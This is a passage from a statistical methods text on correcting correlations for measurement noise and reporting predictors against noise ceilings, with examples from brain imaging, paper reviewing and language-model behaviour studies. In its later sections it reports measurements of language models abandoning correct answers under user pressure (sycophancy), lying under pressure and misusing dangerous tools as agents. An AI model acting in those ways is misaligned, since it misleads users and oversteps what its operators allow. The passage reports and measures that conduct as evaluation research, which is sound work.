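Li and Ni found a more extreme case in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes with about 500 training pictures each. They compared two scores for how hard a picture is for a network to learn. EL2N is the size of the network's error early in training, and dynamic uncertainty is how much the network's probability for the correct class fluctuates during training. Both scores change with the training seed, so Li and Ni averaged each over two seeds. They then correlated the averages within each class and divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' estimated reliabilities.

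The corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and the lowest was −0.06. The largest corrected correlation was about 24,000, but its size depends mostly on a programming choice. Li and Ni replaced any product of reliabilities below one billionth with one billionth, so the correction could multiply a correlation by up to about 32,000.

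Shared noise added to the problem, because both scores came from the same two training runs. Errors in the two scores from one run correlated at 0.28. Li and Ni therefore also took each score from a different seed and used all 50,000 pictures at once. The correlation before correction was then 0.64, and simple division gave between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on how they assigned the seeds. With that many pictures and single-seed reliabilities of about 0.58 and 0.84, the ordinary correction works well.

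### Separate seeds do not fix the division

An obvious remedy is to compute the correlation from one set of seeds and the reliabilities from another. Li and Ni prove that the correction's mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true correlation, is infinite even then. The result counts only the cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive. It needs three conditions:

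- Once the true values are fixed, the observed correlation carries no information about the estimated reliabilities. Separate seeds ensure this.
- The observed correlation is not always zero, and one estimated reliability can land just above zero while the other is positive. Its chance of landing in any small interval there must be at least proportional to the width of the interval.
- The other estimated reliability is always below 1.

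The squared corrected correlation is r²/(R̂_X · R̂_Y), which is at least r²/R̂_X when R̂_Y is below 1. The proof then shows that 1/R̂_X has an infinite average. Suppose estimates close to zero are spread evenly. Estimates between 0.001 and 0.01 are then a tenth as common as those between 0.01 and 0.1, but 1/R̂_X is ten times as large for them, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. The range from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds that amount too, as does each of the infinitely many smaller ranges, so the total is infinite. The argument does not require normally distributed data.

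The typical result can still be good when the average error is infinite. The chance of an estimated ceiling close to zero falls exponentially as the number of units grows, so the theorem matters for small studies with low reliability. In Li and Ni's simulations with 50 units and a reliability of 0.1, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value in more than 60% of runs.

Capping the result at 1 keeps the error finite but reports any value above 1 as perfect prediction. Another common fix is to set a minimum value for the ceiling. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, a brain-imaging study, used a minimum of 0.3 because its corrected correlations otherwise went above 1. This limits the multiplier to 3.3, but results for the noisiest data then depend on the chosen minimum instead of the estimated ceiling.

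### A rule that can decline to correct

Li and Ni replace the arbitrary minimum with a significance test. Their rule uses k replicates of both measures on n units and an observed correlation, preferably from other replicates. It works as follows at their usual significance level of 10%.

1. For each measure, calculate MS_unit and MS_within as for the intraclass correlation, and R̂ = 1 − MS_within/MS_unit.
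2. Test whether each reliability is above zero. The ratio MS_unit/MS_within has to exceed the upper 10% point of the F-distribution with n − 1 and n(k − 1) degrees of freedom. If either measure fails, report the observed correlation and mark it "declined".
3. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability, u = 1 − (1 − R̂)/q, where q is the upper 10% point of the F-distribution with n(k − 1) and n − 1 degrees of freedom.
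4. Check whether the noise depends on the score, using the Spearman correlation across units between each unit's variance over replicates and its mean. If this is beyond ±0.5, resample the units 400 times, take the 90th percentile of R̂, and keep whichever bound is larger.
5. If the observed correlation averages a different number of replicates, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
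6. Divide the observed correlation by √(u_X · u_Y) and cut the result off at −1 and 1.

Dividing by upper bounds makes the correction too small more often than too large. With normally distributed data, there is at least an 80% chance that the corrected value is no larger in magnitude than it would be with the true reliabilities.

The table gives mean squared errors from Li and Ni's simulations. Both measures had a reliability of 0.2 after averaging three replicates.

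| Units | True correlation | No correction | Division, cut off at ±1 | Li and Ni's rule | Runs declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.048 | 12% |

With 100 units or fewer, the rule usually leaves the correlation uncorrected, so its error is about the same as with no correction. With 500 units, it more than halves the mean squared error, to 0.048, but that is still a typical error of 0.22 on a true correlation of 0.4. Leaving the correlation uncorrected adds the most error when the true correlation is high, because noise shrinks 0.8 to about 0.16. In that case, a method whose minimum reliability was set by simulation had a mean squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the rule.

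When reliability is low, the significance test accounts for most of the reduction in error. With 20 units and a reliability of 0.1, leaving it out raised the error from 0.185 to 0.471. With 500 units and a reliability of 0.2, the upper bounds mattered more. Applying the test but dividing by the plain estimates instead of the upper bounds gave an error of 0.063, compared with 0.046 for the full rule in the same runs.

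The guarantees assume normally distributed true values and noise, and equal noise on every unit. When the noise grew strongly with the score, the bound in step 3 covered the true reliability in only 79 to 84% of simulated runs instead of 90%. Resampling the units raised coverage to 87%. Li and Ni do not report how accurate the whole rule is when step 4 takes effect, and they do not claim that the rule is optimal. The rule also cannot correct an observed correlation that shared noise has inflated.

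### When only the measured rates are noisy

A fixed predictor has a reliability of 1, so the correction divides r only by the square root of R̂, the estimated reliability of the measured rates. This correction is milder. At a reliability of 0.2, it multiplies r by 2.2, compared with 5 when both sides are that noisy. But the square of the corrected correlation is r²/R̂, so the mean squared error is infinite under the first two conditions of the theorem.

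The theorem does not apply to behaviour rates calculated from counts. A fixed number of yes-or-no responses allows only finitely many values of R̂, so nonzero values cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. The mean squared error is finite, but R̂ can still be small enough to make the ratio useless.

Li and Ni's rule carries over if we test only the measured rates and divide by √u. This raises the minimum chance that the result is no larger than the correction with the true R from 80% to 90%. With 100 prompts and ten responses each, the measured rates pass the test if R̂ is above about 0.17, and q is about 1.23. In the example with a score of 0.30, an R̂ of 0.40 gives a u of 0.51, so the corrected score is 0.42 instead of the 0.47 we get by dividing by √R̂. R̂ values of 0.10 and 0.02 fail the test, so the score stays at 0.30. In the running example, where R is 0.56, a score of 0.65 becomes 0.81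 instead of 0.87.

These corrected scores may still be slightly too high because behaviour rates violate the assumption of equal noise. The variance of a yes-or-no response, p(1 − p), grows with the rate p up to one half. If no prompt has a measured rate above one half, the Spearman correlation in step 4 is exactly 1, so the rule always calculates the second bound as well and uses the larger of the two.

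The rule also tends to make a predictor look worse than it is, which is cautious only when a researcher wants to show that the predictor is good. A researcher who wants to show that it leaves a lot of room for improvement should divide by the square root of a *lower* confidence bound on R, to attribute as much of the shortfall to noise as the data allow. A score that the rule leaves uncorrected is not an estimate of the predictor's true correlation, which is probably higher.

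### What a ratio above one can mean

Chance alone often pushes a very good predictor's ratio above one. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, studied the one-sided case, in which a fixed model predicts noisy recordings from neurons. For n units with equal noise, their estimate of the squared true correlation amounts to

[r² − (1 − R̂)/(n − 1)] / R̂.

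The corrected estimate is r²/R̂ with a small deduction for the correlation that noise creates by chance. In a simulation of a perfect model with 362 stimuli and four recordings of each, the raw squared correlation averaged 0.67 and the corrected one 1.00, with 90% of the corrected values between 0.93 and 1.07. About half were above 1. Capping those values at 1 would pull the average below the correct value, so anyone averaging over many test sets should keep them as they are.

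A ceiling estimate that is too low has the same effect. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* used the square root of the correlation between two scanning sessions as its ceiling, and its models exceeded that ceiling in 176 of 1,012 combinations of person and task. The five people with the least repeatable scans accounted for 42% of these cases, which suggests that their ceilings were too low. By task, five groups of three closely related tasks accounted for 70% of the cases. Training on related tasks may have improved the models' predictions, but only luck or shared noise can lift a score above a correct ceiling.

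Ceilings can also be systematically too low. Maier and colleagues show that the standard estimates treat every difference between repetitions as noise, even differences that a model could predict. For example, when a prompt is repeated in different contexts, a predictor that reads those contexts could predict the differences they cause. Another method predicts one person's brain recording from other people's recordings and extrapolates to an unlimited number of people. The extrapolation assumes that the predictions stop improving sooner than they do, and it ignores errors in fitting the predictions. Maier and colleagues suggest that these problems may explain why models of the brain often score above ceilings from that method.

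Shared noise is the most serious explanation because it makes the predictor look better than it is. Scoring the same predictor against fresh responses, generated with new contexts and seeds, tests for this directly. If the score falls clearly, the predictor was probably matching noise in the original responses.

A ratio below one can be just as wrong as one above it. In the opening example, the ratio of 0.95 came from an R̂ of 0.10 and is hardly more trustworthy than 2.12, but it looks plausible. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* describes the convention of reporting impossible values as 1.0, which keeps readers from seeing that the original value was impossible.

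### Alternatives to dividing

Researchers can report the score and the ceiling side by side, then multiply a hypothetical true correlation by √R̂ to get an expected score, instead of dividing the observed correlation by √R̂. If the predictor in the opening example had a true correlation of 0.90, its expected scores for the three values of R̂ would be 0.57, 0.28 and 0.13. These differ, but a small R̂ cannot make them very large. Zhang and colleagues argued this way when they reported near-zero correlations between models alongside each model's split-half reliability. The drawback is that two numbers are harder to compare across test sets than one.

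When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend a range from the raw score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1. The lower end of a confidence interval for R can serve the same purpose. In the running example with 1,000 prompts, that lower end is about 0.50, so a score of 0.65 gives a range from 0.65 to 0.92. With 100 prompts, the range is 0.65 to 1.

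A *bootstrap of the whole ratio* gives an interval for the corrected score. It works like the bootstrap over units for R, but each round also recalculates the score and the ratio from the same units. Using the same units matters because one extreme prompt can raise both the score and R̂. Rounds in which R̂ is zero or negative have no ratio, and leaving them out would make the interval too narrow. Counting their ratios as unlimited is safer, and extends the interval to 1 if there are more than a few such rounds.

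Resampling the responses within each unit fails here too. Pospisil and Bair tried it on simulated neurons with 40 stimuli and four recordings of each. The intervals should have contained the true value 80% of the time, but most of them lay entirely below it. They then developed a Bayesian method, but with real neurons its intervals often covered everything from 0 to 1. Li and Ni found a similar problem with another type of interval. It was dependable, but when reliability was 0.2, its average width was about 1.9 on a scale only 2 wide.

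A reader who has only published figures can use a formula from Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*. With a noiseless predictor, it reduces to

SE² = s_r²/R̂ + r² · s_R²/(4R̂³),

where s_r and s_R are the standard errors of the score and of R̂. In the running example with 100 prompts, s_r is about 0.058 and s_R about 0.09. The corrected score of 0.87 then has a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1. Treating R as known would drop the last term and move the lower end up to 0.72.

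In Moss's simulations of heavy-tailed data with a true correlation of 0.90 and reliabilities of 0.60, intervals meant to contain the true correlation 95% of the time did so in 87 to 92% of runs with that term, but in only 52 to 82% without it. For small samples, *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (2019) offers a more conservative method. Moss prefers the bootstrap or a full statistical model when the raw data are available, but such a model cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed. Rouder and colleagues had hoped that hierarchical models, which estimate noise and true differences together, would solve the problem, but found that their main benefit was to show how uncertain the correlations were.

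Collecting more responses per prompt is the only option that reduces the noise itself. The table uses the running example with 100 prompts and assumes normally distributed rates and errors. Its last column gives the standard error that uncertainty about R adds to the ratio.

| Responses per prompt | R | Multiplier 1/√R | Error in the ratio from estimating R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.24 | 40% |
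| 10 | 0.56 | 1.34 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1% |

More prompts would also shrink the last column, but they would not change the multiplier. Rouder and colleagues warn that many participants with few trials each give "high confidence in a greatly biased estimate". With 50 responses per prompt, the raw score is already within about 7% of the corrected one, so dividing makes little difference.

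## How to report a predictor against its ceiling

A predictor with a correlation of 0.61 and a ceiling of 0.87 reaches 70% of its ceiling, and so does one with a correlation of 0.21 and a ceiling of 0.30. The first percentage is fairly secure, but the second depends on a reliability of only 0.09, and a small error in that estimate would change it a lot. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if a study reports the raw correlation and the ceiling as well as their ratio.

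The raw correlation is also better for comparing predictors on the same units. The predictors share one ceiling, so dividing by it cannot change their ranking. Schumacker cites related warnings from a 1996 article by Muchinsky that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones and are not suited to hypothesis tests.

### A complete report for the running example

Suppose a study measures the behaviour on 500 prompts, and a predictor's scores correlate with the measured rates at 0.61. A full report would contain the following.

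| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Target | One trained model's behaviour rate, averaged over contexts and sampling seeds |
| Units | 500 prompts, none excluded |
| Contexts and samples | 10 contexts per prompt, drawn separately for each prompt, with 5 responses in each |
| Raw Pearson correlation | 0.61 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.66) |
| Reliability R | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.79) |
| Ceiling √R | 0.87 (0.85 to 0.89) |
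| Method for R | Intraclass correlation of the context averages |
| What differs between replicates | Contexts and sampling seeds, but not the trained model |
| Ratio to the ceiling, r/√R | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.77) |
| Explainable variance captured, r²/R | 0.49 (0.40 to 0.59) |
| Reference predictors | One fresh response per prompt: 0.29. Another model's measured rates: 0.45. A second measurement of the same size: 0.76 |

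The scores of 0.61 and 0.45 are invented, and the other values follow from the example's variances. The intervals assume normally distributed rates and errors. A real study should bootstrap over prompts, which gives wider intervals when a few prompts have very high rates.

An abstract can use a shorter version: "The predictor correlates with measured behaviour rates at 0.61 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.66) on 500 prompts. Measurement noise limits any predictor that uses only the prompt to a correlation of about 0.87. The predictor's estimated correlation with the true rates is therefore 0.70, and it accounts for 49% of the explainable variance."

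The number of contexts and the number of samples need separate entries because the total number of responses does not determine the ceiling. The entry on replicates lets readers check that the retest drew new contexts, since reusing the original ones makes the ceiling too high.

Naming the method used to estimate the ceiling lets readers check for errors specific to that method, such as a split that puts the same context into both halves. Reporting the number of replicates helps them judge how far to trust the result. *AVID* (2026), a set of brain scans of people imagining scenes, has two recordings per stimulus and presents its ceilings only as "coarse repeatability diagnostics".

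A correlation also doesn't reflect the level of the predictions. If a predictor outputs rates, the report should include its average error and whether its predictions tend to be too high or too low.

### One result, three percentages

The last two figures in the running example's report, 0.70 and 0.49, describe the same result. The first is the predictor's estimated correlation with the true rates. The second is its square, the share of the variance in the true rates that a straight-line function of the predictor's scores explains. The true rates have a standard deviation of 0.10, so guessing the average rate for every prompt would give a typical error of 0.10. The predictor reduces that to 0.07, but "70% of the ceiling" can easily suggest a bigger improvement.

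Some studies divide by R instead of √R, which gives a third figure.

| Calculation | Running example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| r/R | 0.81 | Score relative to a second measurement of the same size |
| r/√R | 0.70 | Correlation with the true rates |
| r²/R | 0.49 | Share of explainable variance captured |

Researchers publish all three under similar names. *BrainVista* (2026), which forecasts brain scans, compares its correlations with the reliability itself and calls this the "reliability ceiling". *AVID* gives its noise ceiling as a percentage of variance, so the running example's ceiling would be 76% in those units rather than 87%.

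d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, confuse the last two rows of the table. Their network predicts the brain activity of people watching films. They divide its correlation by the score of an ideal model, get an average of 0.54 over 1,000 brain regions, and describe this as capturing 54% of the explainable variance. The square of 0.54 is 0.29, so the network captures closer to 30%. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) pairs the quantities correctly. It measures contributions as shares of variance and divides them by the squared ceiling.

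Squaring also removes the sign, so a predictor that correlates with the measured rates at −0.61 would have the same 0.49, even though it tends to rank the prompts in reverse. The ratio r/√R keeps the sign, so it is safer unless the direction was fixed in advance.

### Simple predictors to compare with

A study needs to report how simpler alternatives score on the same units, because a share of the ceiling does not show whether the predictor was worth building.

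An alternative to using a predictor is to sample a few new responses. In the running example, the rate in eight new responses per prompt, each in a new context, would correlate with the measured rates at 0.62. The predictor does about as well, so it saves money only if it costs less than eight responses. The number eight follows from the explainable variance the predictor captures, 0.49, because a measurement with a reliability of 0.49 takes about eight responses. *SCRIBE* makes a similar comparison for word meanings, scoring both its model and the average of a few other raters against the same four held-out raters.

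Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, compare a model with a single human reviewer. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate the abstracts of all 11,513 scored submissions to a machine learning conference. Averaged over three runs, its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.204 with the papers' average reviewer scores. Disagreement among reviewers lowered the ceiling to 0.815. A single reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the paper's other reviewers, so noise in the scores cannot explain most of the model's shortfall.

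The attenuation formula gives almost the same value for the single reviewer. One reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.327, and the average of about three others has a reliability of roughly 0.60, so the formula yields √(0.327 × 0.60), or 0.44.

When the outcome is a yes-or-no decision, the obvious alternative is to guess the same answer every time. Reviewers scored 59.5% of the papers below the acceptance threshold, so always guessing "reject" is right 59.5% of the time. No method that Huang and Zhou tested on the full set was more accurate.

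The best reference predictor often uses information already available in a study. Duan's best reference predictor was an existing trained checkpoint, which outscored every signal available before training. For predicting a model's behaviour, a natural choice is the behaviour of other models on the same units.

### Do models know how they will behave?

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, is a large study that reports ceilings and reference predictors together. It tests whether language models can forecast their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including sycophancy, lying under pressure, demographic bias and forbidden actions by agents. The twelve models are six small to mid-sized ones and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), with each frontier model counted once with reasoning and once without.

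The units are conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is a school or university subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another. Each of fifteen prediction methods gives one score per condition. Blandfort and Pawar calculate a correlation and a ceiling for every combination of model and evaluation, then summarise the results across combinations. The table shows seven of the methods.

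| Predictor | Average correlation | Median share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model's behaviour in newly generated, similar scenarios | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Model's forecast about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Same items, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.36 |
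| Same items, other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Models are poor at forecasting their own behaviour from a description. Seeing the exact test items helps, but a model does no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general (paired difference −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.03). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the forecasts reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave. That conclusion does not depend on the ceilings, because both forecasts are scored against the same noisy rates.

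The ceilings make the low scores easier to interpret. Blandfort and Pawar kept only combinations with an estimated reliability of at least 0.5. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 would still appear as 0.21, so noise probably doesn't explain an average of 0.04. Other models' average behaviour also scored 0.53, which would be hard to reach if the rates were mostly noise.

They describe 0.27 as less than a third of what the ceilings allow, but as a share of explainable variance it is about 0.07. Even the best predictor in the table, at 0.69, explains only about half of the explainable variance.

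The ceilings also help to show how much there is for a model to know about *itself*. Let r_pool be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the other models' average, and c the ceiling. The model-specific share of the reliable variance is then

1 − (r_pool/c)².

Dividing r_pool by c estimates how closely the model's true rates follow the other models, and squaring the result gives the share of variance that they have in common. On the Capability evaluation, which measures accuracy in different subjects, the average r_pool is 0.83. Without a ceiling, the formula would give a model-specific share of about 0.31. With the ceilings, the share is only about 0.04, so most of the apparent model-specific variance was measurement noise. A model therefore has very little model-specific behaviour on this evaluation about which it could show special knowledge.

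The other extreme is an evaluation in which the model works as an airline's customer service agent and users press it to break the rules. Its model-specific share is about 0.97. A failure of self-knowledge means more there, although some of that variation may be impossible for any model to report. The share also depends on which other models are compared, and Blandfort and Pawar use it only to rank the evaluations.

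The ceilings are rough. Blandfort and Pawar simulate repeat measurements from the measured rates, which makes the ceilings too high, as explained earlier, and a predictor's share of its ceiling too low. For methods that read the exact test items, another error pushes the ceilings too low, because the simulation counts differences between the items in a condition as noise even though these methods could predict them.

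### What 7 to 33 conditions can show

Each correlation in the study uses 7 to 33 conditions. With 33 conditions, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.72. With seven conditions, as in the airline evaluation, the same correlation has an interval from −0.41 to 0.91. The model-specific share of 0.97 is much less certain than it looks, because a low r_pool on seven conditions could easily occur by chance.

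Averaging over many combinations removes only some of this uncertainty. Eleven of the twelve models were scored on the same seven tasks in the airline evaluation, so an unusual choice of tasks would affect all eleven scores. Blandfort and Pawar's intervals come from resampling combinations as if they were independent, so they are probably too narrow for claims about new tasks.

Blandfort and Pawar tested the stability of their results by writing down thirteen expected outcomes, based on a separate development set, before scoring the final test conditions. Nine occurred as expected, one partly did, and three did not. The results that rested on the fewest conditions changed most. For example, giving the scenario generator the exact test items improved its predictions by 0.22 in the development set, but the difference was −0.01 in the test set.

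### Leaving out noisy measurements

Blandfort and Pawar excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. Six had an estimated reliability below 0.5. In the other nine, the model did not show the behaviour under any test condition, so the ceiling is undefined.

The exclusion rule uses only the measured behaviour, so researchers can't use it to drop cases where a favoured method did badly, but it doesn't make the remaining cases representative. On PropensityBench, which tests whether agents under pressure misuse dangerous tools, every model forecast that it would never do so. This forecast matched the measured rates exactly for GPT-5.5, with or without reasoning, and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. These are three of the nine undefined cases, so the forecasts get no credit for being right. The study's average error and bias also exclude these cases, and therefore describe self-forecasts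 only where the behaviour varies. A report should list undefined cases separately, with the predicted and measured levels.

Thresholds differ widely between fields and even between papers. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) sets a minimum reliability of 0.10 for its brain recordings. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) keeps brain locations with an estimated noise ceiling above 0.05, and treats that ceiling as a share of variance.

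| Minimum reliability | Ceiling at the minimum | Largest factor by which the correction multiplies a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

A low minimum keeps more data, but it can let the noisiest cases dominate the result if the study divides by the ceiling. It does little harm if the study reports only raw correlations. What passes also depends on whether the study applies the minimum before or after aggregation. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, all 111 valid comparisons between brains passed the minimum of 0.10, but only 18 of the 36 aggregated summaries did.

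The upward bias in Blandfort and Pawar's simulated reliabilities also weakens their threshold, because even pure noise gets an estimate of about one half. Applying the threshold to the lower end of the confidence interval would be stricter. They tried this first but dropped it because it excluded reliable measurements that had few conditions and therefore wide intervals.

Any threshold on estimated reliability favours overestimates. A combination whose true reliability of 0.45 is below the threshold enters the analysis only if its estimate is too high, and that inflated estimate then serves as its ceiling. Researchers can limit this problem by choosing the threshold before they see any predictor's score and by repeating the main analysis with a lower and a higher threshold.

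### Averaging over several evaluations

A single headline number for several evaluations depends on how the researcher combines them. Suppose a predictor has these scores on three evaluations.

| Evaluation | Score | Ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Evaluation C has a reliability of only 0.09, so its perfect ratio is close to meaningless. It still has a large effect on one of the summaries.

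| Summary | All three evaluations | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratios | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Median of the ratios | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Average score divided by average ceiling | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Averaging the ratios gives every evaluation the same weight, however noisy it is. Dividing the average score by the average ceiling weights each ratio by its ceiling, so C counts a third as much as A. This weighted average is more stable, but it reflects the well-measured evaluations more than the others. A single extreme value has little effect on the median, although with few evaluations the median can depend on just one of them.

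*Strangers to Themselves* reports the average of the raw correlations but the median of their ratios to the ceiling, so readers can't recover a typical ceiling by dividing one column by the other. For the method that uses newly generated scenarios, the average correlation is 0.14, but the median share of the ceiling is only 0.10. Dividing a positive score by a ceiling below 1 can only raise it, so the switch from average to median must account for most of the drop. The method did unusually well on one evaluation, at 0.56, which raises the average much more than the median.

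Researchers can also weight correlations by their precision. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked eleven models about their intentions and then tested how they behaved in four tasks. To pool the correlations, they transformed each one with

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n observations. Weighting by precision means giving each correlation a weight of n − 3. In *Strangers to Themselves*, this would give a correlation from 33 conditions 7.5 times the weight of one from seven. The weights reflect only the number of units, so an evaluation with many units and very noisy rates would still count heavily.

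Kocielnik and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.25 when models answered the questions and did the task in one conversation. Leaving out the implicit bias task raised it to 0.40. On that task, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it, with a correlation of −0.59. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative relationship there from research with people, so they had a reason to separate the task. But the results range from −0.59 to 0.67, so no single average describes them.

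The four tasks also differ in how well behaviour repeats. Models' behaviour in conversations with and without the questions was almost identical for implicit bias, partly similar for honesty and not at all similar for sycophancy. A forecast made outside these conversations could not have predicted sycophancy in both. An average over the tasks would make this look like a fault in the forecasts.

Even a correct ceiling does not make scores on different sets of units fully comparable. Huang and Zhou also tested GPT-4o-mini on 232 papers chosen to cover the whole range of reviewer scores. The wider range raised the ceiling from 0.815 to 0.951, and the model's correlation rose from 0.204 to 0.422, or from 25% to 44% of the ceiling. The ceiling corrects for noise in the reviewers' scores, but papers that differ more in quality are also easier to rank.

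The ceiling of 0.951 is slightly too high because Huang and Zhou chose the papers by the same scores they later tried to predict. If quality and reviewer errors are normally distributed, a perfect predictor would reach about 0.93. This difference barely affects the comparison.

### Predictors that change from run to run

GPT-4o-mini's rating of a paper can change when it reads the same abstract again. On the full set of submissions, a single rating had a test-retest reliability of 0.417. Averaging repeated ratings removes some of this noise, and if one rating has a reliability of R_p, averaging k of them should multiply the correlation with the reviewers by

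√{k / [1 + (k − 1)R_p]}.

Huang and Zhou collected five ratings for each of 230 papers from the smaller set. The last column below shows the formula's results with R_p = 0.417.

| Ratings averaged | Measured correlation with reviewers | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.396 | – |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.446 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.482 | 0.54 |

The second rating raised the correlation from 0.396 to 0.460, close to the prediction. Later ratings helped less than predicted. One likely reason is that the reliability of 0.417 comes from the full set, where papers are more alike. A single rating should be more reliable on papers chosen to differ widely, so extra ratings have less noise to remove. A reliability of about 0.59 would fit the result for five ratings. Unlimited ratings would then give a correlation of about 0.51, or 54% of the ceiling, compared with 42%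 for one rating.

Both percentages are legitimate, but they suit different purposes. A conference that plans to run the model once per paper needs the result for a single rating. A researcher who wants to know how much the model can predict from an abstract should average many ratings, or correct for the noise in them as Re Depaolini and Hasson did for their image networks. Either way, the report should state how many runs each prediction used.

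This noise was not the main problem in *Strangers to Themselves*. The models' forecasts from descriptions had split-half reliabilities between 0.8 and 0.95, so removing all the noise from them would raise a correlation by at most 12%. A correlation of 0.04 would rise to no more than about 0.045.

Ordinary confidence intervals usually leave out the predictor's noise. Huang and Zhou point out that they computed theirs by resampling papers while keeping the same ratings. Single ratings gave a correlation of 0.422 in an earlier run and 0.396 in the first of the five new runs. Their main alternative, a tournament in which the model repeatedly chose the better of two papers, scored 0.410, so single ratings were slightly ahead of it in the earlier run and slightly behind in the later one. To include this variation, a study can repeat the whole prediction procedure several times and draw one of the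 runs at random in each round of the bootstrap.

Averaging can also make a comparison unfair. In another method, the model rated five papers together. Three runs scored 0.278, 0.295 and 0.343, while the average of their ratings scored 0.388. Huang and Zhou list that average beside single runs of the other methods, with a note that it combines three runs.

Comparing methods that use the same number of model calls avoids this problem. The tournament used about five calls per paper and scored 0.410. Direct ratings averaged over five calls per paper scored 0.482, a much clearer lead than in either single run.
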